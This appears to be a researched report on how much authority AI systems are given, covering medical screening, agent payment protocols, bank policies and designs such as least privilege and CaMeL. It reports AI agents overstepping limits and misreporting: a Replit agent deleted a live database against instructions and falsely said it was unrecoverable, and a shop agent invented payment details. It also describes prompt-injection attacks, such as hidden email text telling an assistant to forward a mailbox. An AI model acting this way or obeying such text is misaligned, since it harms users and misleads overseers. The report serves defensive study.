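Some medical systems already make decisions without a doctor. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. Staff in an ordinary clinic take the pictures, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in a year. In the trial behind the authorisation, it correctly identified 87% of patients with the disease and 91% of those without it.

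Much of the benefit comes from patients who would otherwise get no examination. In a later trial with 164 young people with diabetes, all of those offered the AI test in the clinic completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist. Software that only advised specialists would not have helped patients who never saw one. The software's authority is also narrow, because a specialist examines everyone it refers and a patient it wrongly clears should be screened again a year later. A fast-moving case could still do lasting damage in the meantime.

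Utah extended this kind of authority to prescriptions in January 2026. Its pilot with the company Doctronic lets an AI system renew about 190 routine medicines without a doctor's approval, but not start new ones. Drugs such as opioids are excluded. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may handle that class alone. These reviews will mostly reveal common mistakes, since 250 renewals could easily include no example of a mistake that occurs once in a thousand.

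### Electricity grids and industrial plants

Grid operators must continuously match supply to demand, and conventional software already does most of this. Protective relays cut off faulty lines in a fraction of a second, automatic controls adjust power stations every few seconds, and in the large US markets a program sets new output levels every five minutes. People supervise, plan for equipment failures and decide on emergency measures.

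In electricity systems, AI mainly forecasts demand, wind and sunshine. Some of these forecasts go straight into the programs that schedule power stations, so a forecast that seems purely advisory can change physical output before anyone reads it. The limits built into those programs then have to contain the effects of a bad forecast. The value of the forecasts is often unclear. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that researchers in its field report how accurate a prediction is but rarely how much energy it saves.

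Official guidance favours keeping people responsible for industrial control. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the systems that run power stations, water works and factories. It recommends human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms and advises against letting large language models make safety decisions. The guidance is not binding, and it would still allow AI to adjust settings within limits that other equipment enforces.

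Fail-safes that rely on people also depend on those people staying in practice. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) raises this concern about data-centre staff as AI becomes more involved in operating decisions.

### Where advice is enough

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to approve each one, such as braking or changing coolant settings every few seconds. Speed alone does not require advanced AI, however, because relays and simple controllers already act faster than people. A plant that withholds authority from AI gives up the improvement over that existing automation, such as the 9% and 13% that Luo and colleagues measured. An AI can also propose new rules for a simple controller, which a person approves once and the controller then applies thousands of times.

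AI that only gives advice captures little of the economic value when a person must attend for the whole task, as in driving, or when no qualified person is available, as in retinal screening. It can capture a good deal when a person can check the result much faster than they could produce it, or when several people used to do the same check.

Part of the remaining difference depends on whether people can undo mistakes. An operator can return a cooling plant to its old rules within minutes, while ExxonMobil limited its AI to giving advice on well equipment that engineers cannot replace once it is underground. Driverless taxis are an exception, since a fatal crash is irreversible. Regulators can accept them because human drivers make the same kind of mistake, and because millions of trips produce enough minor crashes to compare the two. Chemical plants have no such record because their worst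 accidents are too rare to provide one. The taxi comparison covers ordinary crashes of individual cars, so it provides little evidence about a fault in the software that all 3,000 cars share.

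## Payments: how AI agents are given money to spend

Mistaken payments are generally harder to undo than bad software changes but easier to undo than car crashes. A shopper can return most goods and dispute many card charges, but a bank transfer is hard to recall. A payment in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value such as one dollar, is normally final. The simplest way to let an AI agent pay is to give it a card number or a bank login, but the agent can then buy anything its owner could. Since 2025, card networks and technology companies have been building narrower permissions, which differ in what they limit and in who can refuse a payment.

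### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to buy a racket and some balls for under $300 from a shop called Tennis Warehouse. The example comes from Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft standard, developed with Google, for recording what a user has allowed an agent to buy. Google's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which specifies a similar system called AP2, supplies several of the steps.

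The agent first turns the user's request into limits that software can check, such as spending at most $300 and buying only from a particular shop. Because the agent may have misread the request, the user then sees the limits in a separate program and signs them. AP2 does not allow a language model to run this program. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets log-in standards, Verifiable Intent also requires a biometric step, which could be a fingerprint or face scan.

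The result is a record with three layers of digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. The company that issued or stores the card signs the first layer, which ties the card to the user's device for about a year. The user signs the second, which contains the user's limits, identifies the one agent that may use it, and lasts from 24 hours to 30 days. The agent signs the third after choosing the goods. It contains the final basket and price and expires after about five minutes. If anyone changed $300 to $3,000 after the user signed, the signature would no longer match.

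A user who is present can instead approve the purchase by signing the exact basket and price, and the agent only passes on the signed record. When the user signs limits and leaves, the last human decision is setting the $300 cap.

The agent next sends the payment part of the record to the card provider, which checks it against the limits and returns a limited credential, often a token that hides the card number. The shop checks that the agent approved the same basket the shop had offered and signed, and that the basket fits the user's limits. The shop's payment processor confirms that the credential belongs to this sale. The user's bank approves or declines the charge, and can decline it even if every signature is valid.

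If the user disputes a purchase, the parties can combine the signed limits with the receipts to show what the user allowed and what each of them received. Mastercard's announcement of the system, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), presents this audit trail as a way to settle disputes quickly and fairly. However, neither specification includes rules for deciding who wins.

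AP2 treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker and requires ordinary code, not a language model, to do the checking. But it relies on the agent to obey the rule against using a signed permission at a second shop unless the first rejects the sale. An agent that broke this rule could spend the same $300 several times. One shop cannot see sales at another, so only the card provider or the network could enforce the rule.

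### Where each system puts the limit

| System | What it limits | Who can enforce the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | Amount, shops and how long the permission lasts | The shop, the card provider and Mastercard's network |
| Mastercard Agent Pay for Machines | A budget for a whole task | Software on Mastercard's network |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Purchases made with a token that carries the user's limits | Visa's network and the user's bank |
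| Google's AP2 | Amount, payment method and basket | The shop checks the basket; the card provider and network check the payment |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | One purchase at one shop, up to a maximum amount | The payment processor, such as Stripe |
| x402 | The exact amount of one stablecoin payment | The blockchain, for that payment; the owner's wallet, for any total |

Mastercard launched Agent Pay in April 2025. In September 2026 it added a virtual card that people can give to an agent. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that cardholders can cap spending, restrict the agent to certain shops or require approval before checkout. Visa was still deploying its competing product at the time.

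Agent Pay for Machines, which Mastercard (2026) launched in June, handles payments as small as a fraction of a cent. In Mastercard's example, a coffee shop wants an agent to build its website. The agent finds suppliers of photographs, web hosting and a domain name, and presents a plan with an estimated budget. The owner approves the plan and sets a spending limit, and this one decision covers every payment in the task. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, records the limit. The agent then pays suppliers with digital vouchers, which they add up and submit together for payment in ordinary money or stablecoins.

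The Agentic Commerce Protocol began with purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025. The user confirmed each order, and OpenAI then sent the payment processor a credential that worked only for that shop and amount. In March 2026 OpenAI stepped back from this checkout, let merchants use their own, and concentrated on helping people find products. This suggests that OpenAI valued recommending products more than having the power to complete the sale, at least in the checkout's first form.

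Coinbase introduced the x402 protocol in 2025 and named it after 402, the web's code for "payment required". When an agent requests a paid page, the server replies with a price. The agent signs a stablecoin payment for exactly that amount and receives the page. Nobody can take more than the agent signed for, but the basic protocol does not limit how many payments the agent signs. The owner has to set that limit in the wallet software or keep only a small balance in the wallet. The payments do not go through a bank or card network that could decline or reverse them.

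These systems are starting to converge. Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, calls the contributions a step towards a common foundation. Companies are also competing to control the permissions. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that Visa and Mastercard want to own the rules for authorising agents as well as process their payments.

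These limits are easier to apply to numbers and names than to quality. Software can enforce the $300 cap and the choice of shop, but Verifiable Intent treats a product's name, brand, colour and size as background information. An agent could buy the wrong racket for $290 and pass every check. *An Economy of AI Agents* compares this to writing a contract, because nobody can list in advance every choice they would want the agent to make.

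### Agents that ran shops and traded

Experiments have shown that agents can lose money through bad judgement alone. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800, a loss limited by the shop's size. According to the summary in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), the agent invented payment details, priced items below cost and gave in easily to requests for discounts. A spending cap would not have prevented these mistakes, because most of the money was lost on sales.

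Anthropic reported a second round of this experiment, Project Vend, in December 2025, with newer models, better tools and shops in more cities. Loss-making weeks mostly stopped. Part of the improvement came from procedures, such as making the agent look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager, but it tended to approve customers' requests for lenient treatment. Employees could still steer the shop into bad deals, and it was once ready to agree to a contract for future deliveries of onions, a type of contract that US law bans. When Wall Street Journal staff tested a version in their newsroom, they persuaded it to give away stock, including a PlayStation, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

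Errors were easier to catch under these conditions because the customers knew they were dealing with an experiment and had little to gain. They were also unusually keen to trick the agent. The results are therefore better evidence of how such an agent can fail than of how often it would fail in an ordinary shop.

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, released in November 2025, simulated a market with 100 customer agents looking for restaurants or home repairs and 300 business agents selling to them. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool showed them the right businesses, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. They also strongly favoured the first offer they received over later, better ones. The researchers had some sellers make false claims or hide instructions in their messages. Some models, including GPT-4o, sent all their payments to these sellers,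 while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. No real money was involved, and newer models may do better.

A signed limit would stop some of these attacks. If the user allowed only Tennis Warehouse, the agent could not pay a dishonest seller elsewhere, however persuasive that seller's message. A user who signed "any shop, under $300" would not have this protection. But choosing the shop in advance gives up some of the benefit of having an agent search the market.

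When AI agents bargain for users, the users can get a worse deal without noticing. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites experiments in which some models got much better deals than others. In Anthropic's Project Deal, 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them, and the agents made 186 deals. Employees with a stronger model got better prices, but those with the weaker one generally did not notice that they had done worse. Asking such users to approve each deal would do little to protect them, because they could not tell a poor deal from a good one.

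If many shoppers' agents run on the same model, their mistakes also stop cancelling out. *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that prices could stop reflecting what people want if agents shared a bias towards certain marketplaces, or if someone manipulated the agents' choices. Each purchase might be within the shopper's spending limit, and no single bank or shop would see anything wrong.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase

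Under US payment law, a cardholder's liability for a charge depends mainly on whether they authorised it, not on whether the purchase was a good one. A cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card, and card networks usually waive even that. But a charge is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Someone who gives an agent a card and tells it to shop has authorised it to spend. Sharing a bank login with an agent usually authorises its transfers too. US law also recognises contracts that software makes for its user, even if no person reviewed them.

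Cardholders can still dispute charges for goods that never arrived or that differ from the seller's description, but these rights protect them from sellers, not from their own AI agents.

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief used the card number | The bank or the shop, apart from at most $50 |
| The agent bought the wrong racket within the limits | The user, unless the shop accepts a return |
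| The agent paid a fake shop by credit card and nothing arrived | The seller's side, if the user disputes the charge in time |
| The agent paid more than the signed limit | Unsettled |
| The agent sent stablecoins to the wrong seller | The user, unless the seller refunds them |

The signed record matters most in the fourth case, because it can show whether the agent ignored the limit or someone failed to check it. The record does not determine who must pay. Mastercard told Sataua that people would have the same protections as in an ordinary card purchase. When asked who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorised purchase, it pointed to Verifiable Intent and did not name a party.

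Some banks plan to tell customers that letting an agent use their card is equivalent to lending the card to a relative or friend, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in November 2026. Payment executives told the newspaper that agents' purchases were already leading to more returns than purchases people make themselves, and to more fraud, including orders from fake shops. If banks apply the comparison strictly, users will bear most losses from an agent's bad choices, although they cannot improve the agent and may not understand how it chooses.

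The company that makes the agent is in a better position to prevent such losses. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* reports that Meta covers damage, loss and some other problems with Muse, its personal agent, up to $1,000 per claim. This gives Meta a reason to reduce mistakes, but the cover is voluntary, and the cap would not cover a larger loss, such as an emptied bank account. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* concludes that responsibility for an unintended transfer would depend on the circumstances, the law and the contracts involved.

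### The split among banks

In October 2026, several large US banks stopped outside AI agents from moving money in customers' accounts. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four big firms set this restriction within a week. By November, the banks disagreed about credit cards.

| Bank | Outside agents in deposit accounts | Agents paying with the bank's credit cards |
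|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Can read data through approved connections, but not pay | Blocked when customers give them card details |
| Citigroup | Can read limited data through approved connections, but not pay | Allowed |
| Bank of America | Restricted; the bank wants a person to approve money leaving | Allowed |
| Capital One | Restricted | Allowed |

*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America will keep its restriction while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. Treating cards and accounts differently makes sense for customers, because a bank can decline or reverse a card charge but may struggle to recover a transfer. It also suits the banks, which earn fees when agents shop with their cards, while agents with access to deposit accounts could move customers' idle money to rivals that pay more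 interest. Albu reports that lenders have raised that possibility with regulators.

There is little evidence of harm so far. According to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, the reports behind the restrictions describe a risk but do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. The brokerage Charles Schwab was blocking only tens of attempts by major agents each week. But banks may not detect every agent, since one that uses a customer's password looks much like the customer.

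JPMorgan still allows AI some authority over money. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports that the bank has begun piloting Smart Cash, its own tool that forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to earn more interest. The bank prevents outside agents from doing something similar. When the tool is its own, a bank can test and monitor it, is easier to hold responsible for its mistakes, and keeps the deposits.

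JPMorgan's block on cards is incomplete. Stripe's Link wallet can pay a shop with a one-time virtual card for the exact purchase amount and then charge the customer's real card. Mint reports that this works for JPMorgan's Chase cards. Shops complain that it costs them more, because the networks class the virtual card as commercial, and some say it complicates returns. Executives at other large banks consider it difficult or impossible to identify and block agents, which limits how long one bank could keep them out under competitive pressure.

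Sellers also disagree about whether to accept purchases by AI agents. Amazon blocked Muse from making purchases in September, and United Airlines said in November that it would keep personal AI assistants out of its booking systems. Walmart said it would let customers authorise agents and distinguish agents' purchases from the customers' own. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework that places autonomous payment agents in the highest risk tier.

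### How many people want to give up the final click

Demand for agents that buy without asking is weak so far. Mint reports that agents still make few card purchases, though payment executives expect the number to grow substantially. Sataua reports on a survey of US and UK fashion shoppers commissioned by ACI Worldwide, a payments company. Only 7% would let an AI assistant buy under preset conditions without their approval of each purchase, and more than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them at all. The features they valued most, price alerts and comparisons between shops, don't require authority to spend. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* cites a survey in which 52% of consumers wanted to choose how to pay when an agent lined up a $300 purchase.

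Wheeler and colleagues found more willingness in a broader study, published in November 2026. They asked 289 US adults how much of various tasks they would want a fully capable AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

| | Travel | Personal finance |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| Wanted AI to do the whole task | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| Wanted AI to do none of it | 10.4% | 18.7% |
| Median price they would pay per month | $3 | $5 |

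Travel scored highest of the nine areas of life in the study. These figures do not measure willingness to let an AI pay, because the tasks in each area were not all purchases. The sample is also skewed towards people who favour AI, since everyone had used it before and 62% had a positive attitude to it. People who expected AI to save them money, or had already used it for the task, wanted to delegate more, so demand could rise with experience.

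In written answers to Wheeler and colleagues' questions about imagined agents, many participants wanted AI to do much of the work while they kept the important decisions. One wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming. Only 8.8% of usable answers explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or final control, while 48% asked the AI to carry out the task. People who did not mention approval may have taken it for granted or may not have cared about it, and answers about imagined agents cannot show which.

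For ordinary shopping, an agent can save most of the user's time without permission to pay. If a person would spend 30 minutes comparing rackets and one minute checking the order and paying, an agent that does the comparison saves about 97% of that time, provided the person trusts the comparison and does not repeat it. Permission to buy would add more when the user is away when the purchase has to be made, as when a price drops overnight or concert tickets sell out in minutes. It would also help with routine reorders, where checking the basket may be most of the work.

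Payments between machines can be so small that having a person approve each one costs more than the payment itself. *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments* (Weiss, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys data from a website piece by piece. If each piece costs a tenth of a cent, and a person paid $30 an hour needs five seconds to approve it, the approval costs about 40 times as much as the data. A business that wanted this service would have to let the agent make each payment by itself, but it could approve a total budget in advance, which would limit how much it could lose.

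## Designs that limit permissions, losses and irreversible actions

A signed spending limit lets an agent act without asking, but only within bounds that other software enforces. Engineers can apply the same approach outside payments by narrowing what an agent can do, making its actions reversible, or capping the damage it can do before somebody notices. These designs improve safety but reduce how much useful work agents do, and recent experiments show the rough size of that reduction.

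### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a system only the permissions its current task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle for computer systems in 1975, but companies seldom apply it strictly to their staff. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task, so companies grant them by job. An accounts clerk can open every invoice all year, even if today's work concerns only three. An AI agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and work out the right permissions for each task.

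An agent that has to chase one customer for an unpaid bill could receive a credential that opens only that customer's invoices, allows messages only to that customer's address, and expires after an hour. If a misleading document then led the agent to try to open the payroll records, the payroll system would refuse access because the agent had no payroll credential. Better reasoning alone would not give it one, so the protection should last as agents become more capable. It would fail if the agent could break into the system that issues the credentials, and OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face.

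*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several limits on an agent's permissions: which tools it can see, when it may use them, which file, recipient or amount it may specify, how much data it gets back, and how much authority it can pass to a helper agent. Developers are tempted to grant broad access at the start because flexibility makes an agent valuable. Software that derives permissions from a request in ordinary language can also grant too much access if the request is ambiguous.

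*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tying permissions to the current task instead of to the agent, and requiring explicit authorisation for anything beyond that task. It also recommends that cloud companies provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and the network, because a company using an agent cannot enforce limits on it without such environments.

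Strict limits also stop some legitimate work. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested a system that checks an agent's privileged actions against fixed rules and tries them in an isolated environment. The system reduced the success rate of attacks from 98.3% to 7.7%, but it refused 20.4% of legitimate actions, or 11.1% after the researchers reviewed each case. A separate experiment relied on written instructions to Claude Opus 5, which blocked only one of 30 legitimate requests but allowed 53 of 59 attempts to get round the rules. The two experiments used different cases, so their results are only roughly comparable.

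A gate that wrongly refuses one action in nine can still save a lot of human time. If an agent takes 100 legitimate privileged actions a day and a person needs two minutes to approve each, approving them all takes 200 minutes, while reviewing only the 11 or so wrongly refused ones takes about 22. *Bounded Agents* (2026) measured how limiting the authority that agents pass to one another affects task success. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a simulated person available to approve some of the blocked actions, the limits reduced task success by 8.6 percentage points.

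### Meta's Rule of Two

Many of these limits are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text where an agent will read it, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will follow it as an instruction. The harm this can do depends on what else the agent is allowed to do. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a summary of a workshop run by the US standards agency, sorts agents by whether they can only read, write within constraints or write freely, and by whether their surroundings are trusted. A research agent that searches the open web reads untrusted material but changes nothing. An agent that operates a whole computer on the open internet reads untrusted material and can also write freely.

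In October 2025 Meta published a simple rule for such combinations, which it called the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- it processes content that an outsider could have written
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

If a task needs all three, Meta says a person or some other reliable check has to approve the agent's actions. An email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the whole mailbox and sends replies has all three. Its owner could let it read only mail from known senders, keep it out of old mail, or let it draft replies without sending them. Drafting loses the least value when replies are few and important, since a person can read and send each one in seconds. An assistant that answers thousands of routine messages would lose most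 of its value that way, so its owner would do better to keep it away from private data.

The rule does not make every pair of properties safe. Simon Willison pointed out soon after Meta published the rule that an agent that reads outsiders' text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. The rule also does not address mistakes an agent makes without being tricked, as when the Claude agent at Anthropic tried to shut down processes across two thousand pods.

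### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in 2025, lets an agent have all three properties but keeps outsiders' text away from the part that decides what to do. Co-author Florian Tramèr explains in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that an agent receives everything as text, and that models are still far from reliable at telling instructions from data.

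*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. One language model, called the privileged model, receives this request but never receives the email. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, uses a second model to find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address.

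An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email and labels it untrusted. The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so it cannot send anything. The interpreter labels the address untrusted too, because it came from the email. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a rule that the assistant may write only to recipients the user trusts. If Bob's address is on the trusted list, the interpreter sends the reminder. If the address is unfamiliar, it asks the user to approve it.

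Suppose the email contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The privileged model never reads that text, and the program it wrote has no step that forwards a mailbox. The hidden text could still lead the quarantined model to return the wrong address, but the rule on recipients would catch an unfamiliar one. The assistant may send messages without asking, but only to trusted people and only as the user's request requires.

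Willison prefers this to training another AI model to spot attacks, because attackers can search for the 1% that a 99% effective detector misses. But someone has to write and maintain the security rules, and users who get too many approval requests may start agreeing to everything.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, but the gap varies widely between tests. Most measurements use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in office software, Slack, banking and travel. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared CaMeL's published scores with their own runs of GPT-4o. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL beside a rival defence. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, used AssetOpsBench, in which one agent assigns parts of a professional task to four specialist agents.

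| Measured by | Test | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | AgentDojo, no attacks | 53.6% | 83.0% with no defence |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | AgentDojo, under attack | 54.5% | 50.0% with no defence |
| *SecureClaw* | AgentDojo, no attacks | 29.9% | 60.8% with SecureClaw |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | AssetOpsBench, average of five models | 21.6 points fewer | No defence |
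| Peters-Gill and colleagues | AssetOpsBench, two strongest models | 13.4 points fewer | No defence |

Attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time against unprotected GPT-4o and never against CaMeL. Under attack, CaMeL also completed slightly more of the users' tasks, because attacks divert an unprotected agent from its work. But by these figures, CaMeL would get more work done overall only if attacks occurred in more than about 87% of tasks, so preventing harm has to be the main reason to use it. If one task in 100 meets an attack, CaMeL is worth using when a successful attack does more than about 50 times as much harm as a completed task does good. That could easily be true of a bank transfer but is unlikely for a restaurant booking.

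CaMeL fails tasks mainly because the privileged model must write its plan before the data is read. The model cannot plan for a request such as "do what Alice asks in her email", since the steps are in the email. It also needs the format of each tool's output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this to every tool's description to get reasonable results. In *AgentDyn* (2026), which tests agents in changing environments, CaMeL completed no tasks with any of four older models. The testers had told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, so no person could help an agent that got stuck.

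Stronger models seem to work better under the restriction, but on standard tests they are also less vulnerable without it. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against an unprotected Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that these results don't show the models are immune, because more determined testers have successfully attacked every frontier model they tried.

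Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured these losses without CaMeL's security rules. They kept only the separation between plan and data, because the results would have depended on which rules they chose. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching the rules on halves CaMeL's success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A bank is unlikely to leave them off, so the measured loss of 13 to 22 points probably understates the loss under full protection in such work.

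### Cheaper and stronger successors

Garby and colleagues designed a programming language in which every piece of data carries a label saying whether it is secret or untrusted, and used software to check a proof that the labels work. Their agent, which always enforces its rules, did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL does with its rules off. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. If the banking result carries over to other work, much of the performance CaMeL loses with its rules on is due to how it enforces them, not to having them.

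*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Such an agent normally decides each click after seeing the result of the last one, which CaMeL does not allow. The paper's planner instead writes out in advance what to do in each situation it can foresee, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

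The resulting system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, the desktop test also used to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, and improved some smaller models by up to 19%. The study counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, which favours the system because a real user would not know which attempt to keep. An attacker still cannot add steps to the plan but may influence which branch the system follows, so Foerster and colleagues tested using a second model to check the first model's description of the screen. Losing at least 43% of its performance makes a frontier agent much less useful, which may explain why computer-use products still rely on other protections.

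CaMeL also uses many tokens (the units of text a model processes). In tests on small models, *CapLite* (2026) used 17,100 tokens per task, against 93,700 for CaMeL and 28,000 for an unprotected agent. It completed as many tasks as CaMeL and let no attacks through, while CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935. Three other defences completed 6 to 12 percentage points more tasks under attack, but each let through more than 200 attacks.

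*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks a CaMeL plan before any of it runs. In one example, a company requires its incident team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the agent reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a map of every path it could follow and searches for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it returns that path to the model, which repairs the plan before the agent acts, so nobody has to undo a half-finished job.

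These results come from benchmarks, and few companies seem to have tried the designs in ordinary work. In *Inside the lethal trifecta blast radius reduction in AI agent deployments*, the security company Sophos calls CaMeL a particularly strong defence but says nobody has built a version ready for commercial use.

### Permissions that combine

Permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read customer records but not send anything can do little harm, as can one that can send email but has no access to confidential data. If the two work together, they can disclose every record. Reviewers who approve permissions one at a time can easily miss this. Checking combinations is much more work, since an agent with 20 permissions has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

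*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds that an agent may have power over data it cannot open. If it can approve another agent's request for access, its own permissions do not show the full extent of its influence. A useful review therefore covers everything the agent can reach, directly or through others.

A team of agents can be vulnerable even when each agent is protected separately. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each agent in a team its own copy of CaMeL. When one agent passed a request to another, the receiving agent treated the whole message as coming from its user, including any part that came from an untrusted document. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any such team has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the untrusted label on the data. Attacks succeeded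 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate copies and never with the remedy. The remedy reduced task success on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose banning particular combinations of tools and requiring a check by a person or by fixed rules before a series of steps changes anything. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn that when instructions pass through a chain of agents, each agent may carry out a request that breaks no rule but no longer matches what the user wanted. They want agents to stop and ask when a request is permitted but ambiguous. Answering those questions would take back some of the human time that delegation saves.

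### Permissions that only grow

Permissions tend to accumulate because people notice a missing permission at once, when the agent stops working, but an unnecessary one causes no trouble until the agent misuses it. An administrator who gives an agent extra access for an urgent job has no strong reason to remember it months later.

The simplest remedy is to make access expire unless somebody renews it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes making the agent consider permissions while it plans. Existing controls block forbidden actions but give the agent no reason to prefer a method that needs less access, and agents often choose a powerful tool where a weaker one would do. Under the proposal, the planner would incur a penalty for each additional permission and a continuing penalty for holding unused ones, and it could release permissions as a step in its plan.

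Suppose an agent needs last month's sales total. It can add up four weekly reports it already has access to, or request control of the whole sales database and get the total in one step. If it tries only to minimise steps, it will request the database. If the extra access carries a penalty equal to ten steps, it will use the reports. Whenever the agent gives up access, software outside the agent must revoke it, because otherwise the agent could start using it again.

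### Actions that can be undone

An agent can safely have more freedom when people can reverse what it does. An action counts as reversible if someone can fully undo its effects at an acceptable cost before the harm spreads. Tomašev and colleagues class drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible, and sending the email, making a trade or deleting the database as irreversible. They would require tighter control over irreversible actions.

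Engineers can make some otherwise irreversible actions reversible. An agent can work on a copy of a company's records until a person or a test accepts the changes. A snapshot saves the state of a system so that someone can restore it. A delay gives someone time to cancel an action, as when Gmail waits up to 30 seconds before sending a message.

*GoEX* (2024), by Shishir Patil and colleagues at Berkeley, argues that people find it easier to judge a result they can see than an action the system proposes. It suggests letting agents act before a person checks their work if an undo function exists or the damage can be contained. A person can then review a sample. If an agent makes 200 reversible changes a day and a person checks 20 of them at random, a fault that affects 5% of the changes has about a 64% chance of appearing in the sample on the first day and 87% by the end of the second. The person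 can roll back every affected change after checking a tenth of the total. A fault that affects one change in 1,000 would probably go unnoticed for weeks, by which time undoing it might be much harder.

Undo functions can make agents more useful as well as safer. STRATUS (2025), from researchers at the University of Illinois and IBM, repairs faults in cloud services. If the service gets worse, the system reverses its own changes and tries again. On two sets of test problems, it succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier systems.

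In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to change nothing. The agent also wrongly said the data could not be recovered, but the customer restored it. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones. The case shows why people should keep snapshots where an agent cannot delete them, and should test recovery themselves rather than rely on what the agent says. Restoring a snapshot still loses any changes made after it was taken. A shop that takes 500 orders an hour and saves a snapshot every hour would lose an average of 250 orders per restoration.

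### Actions that cannot be undone

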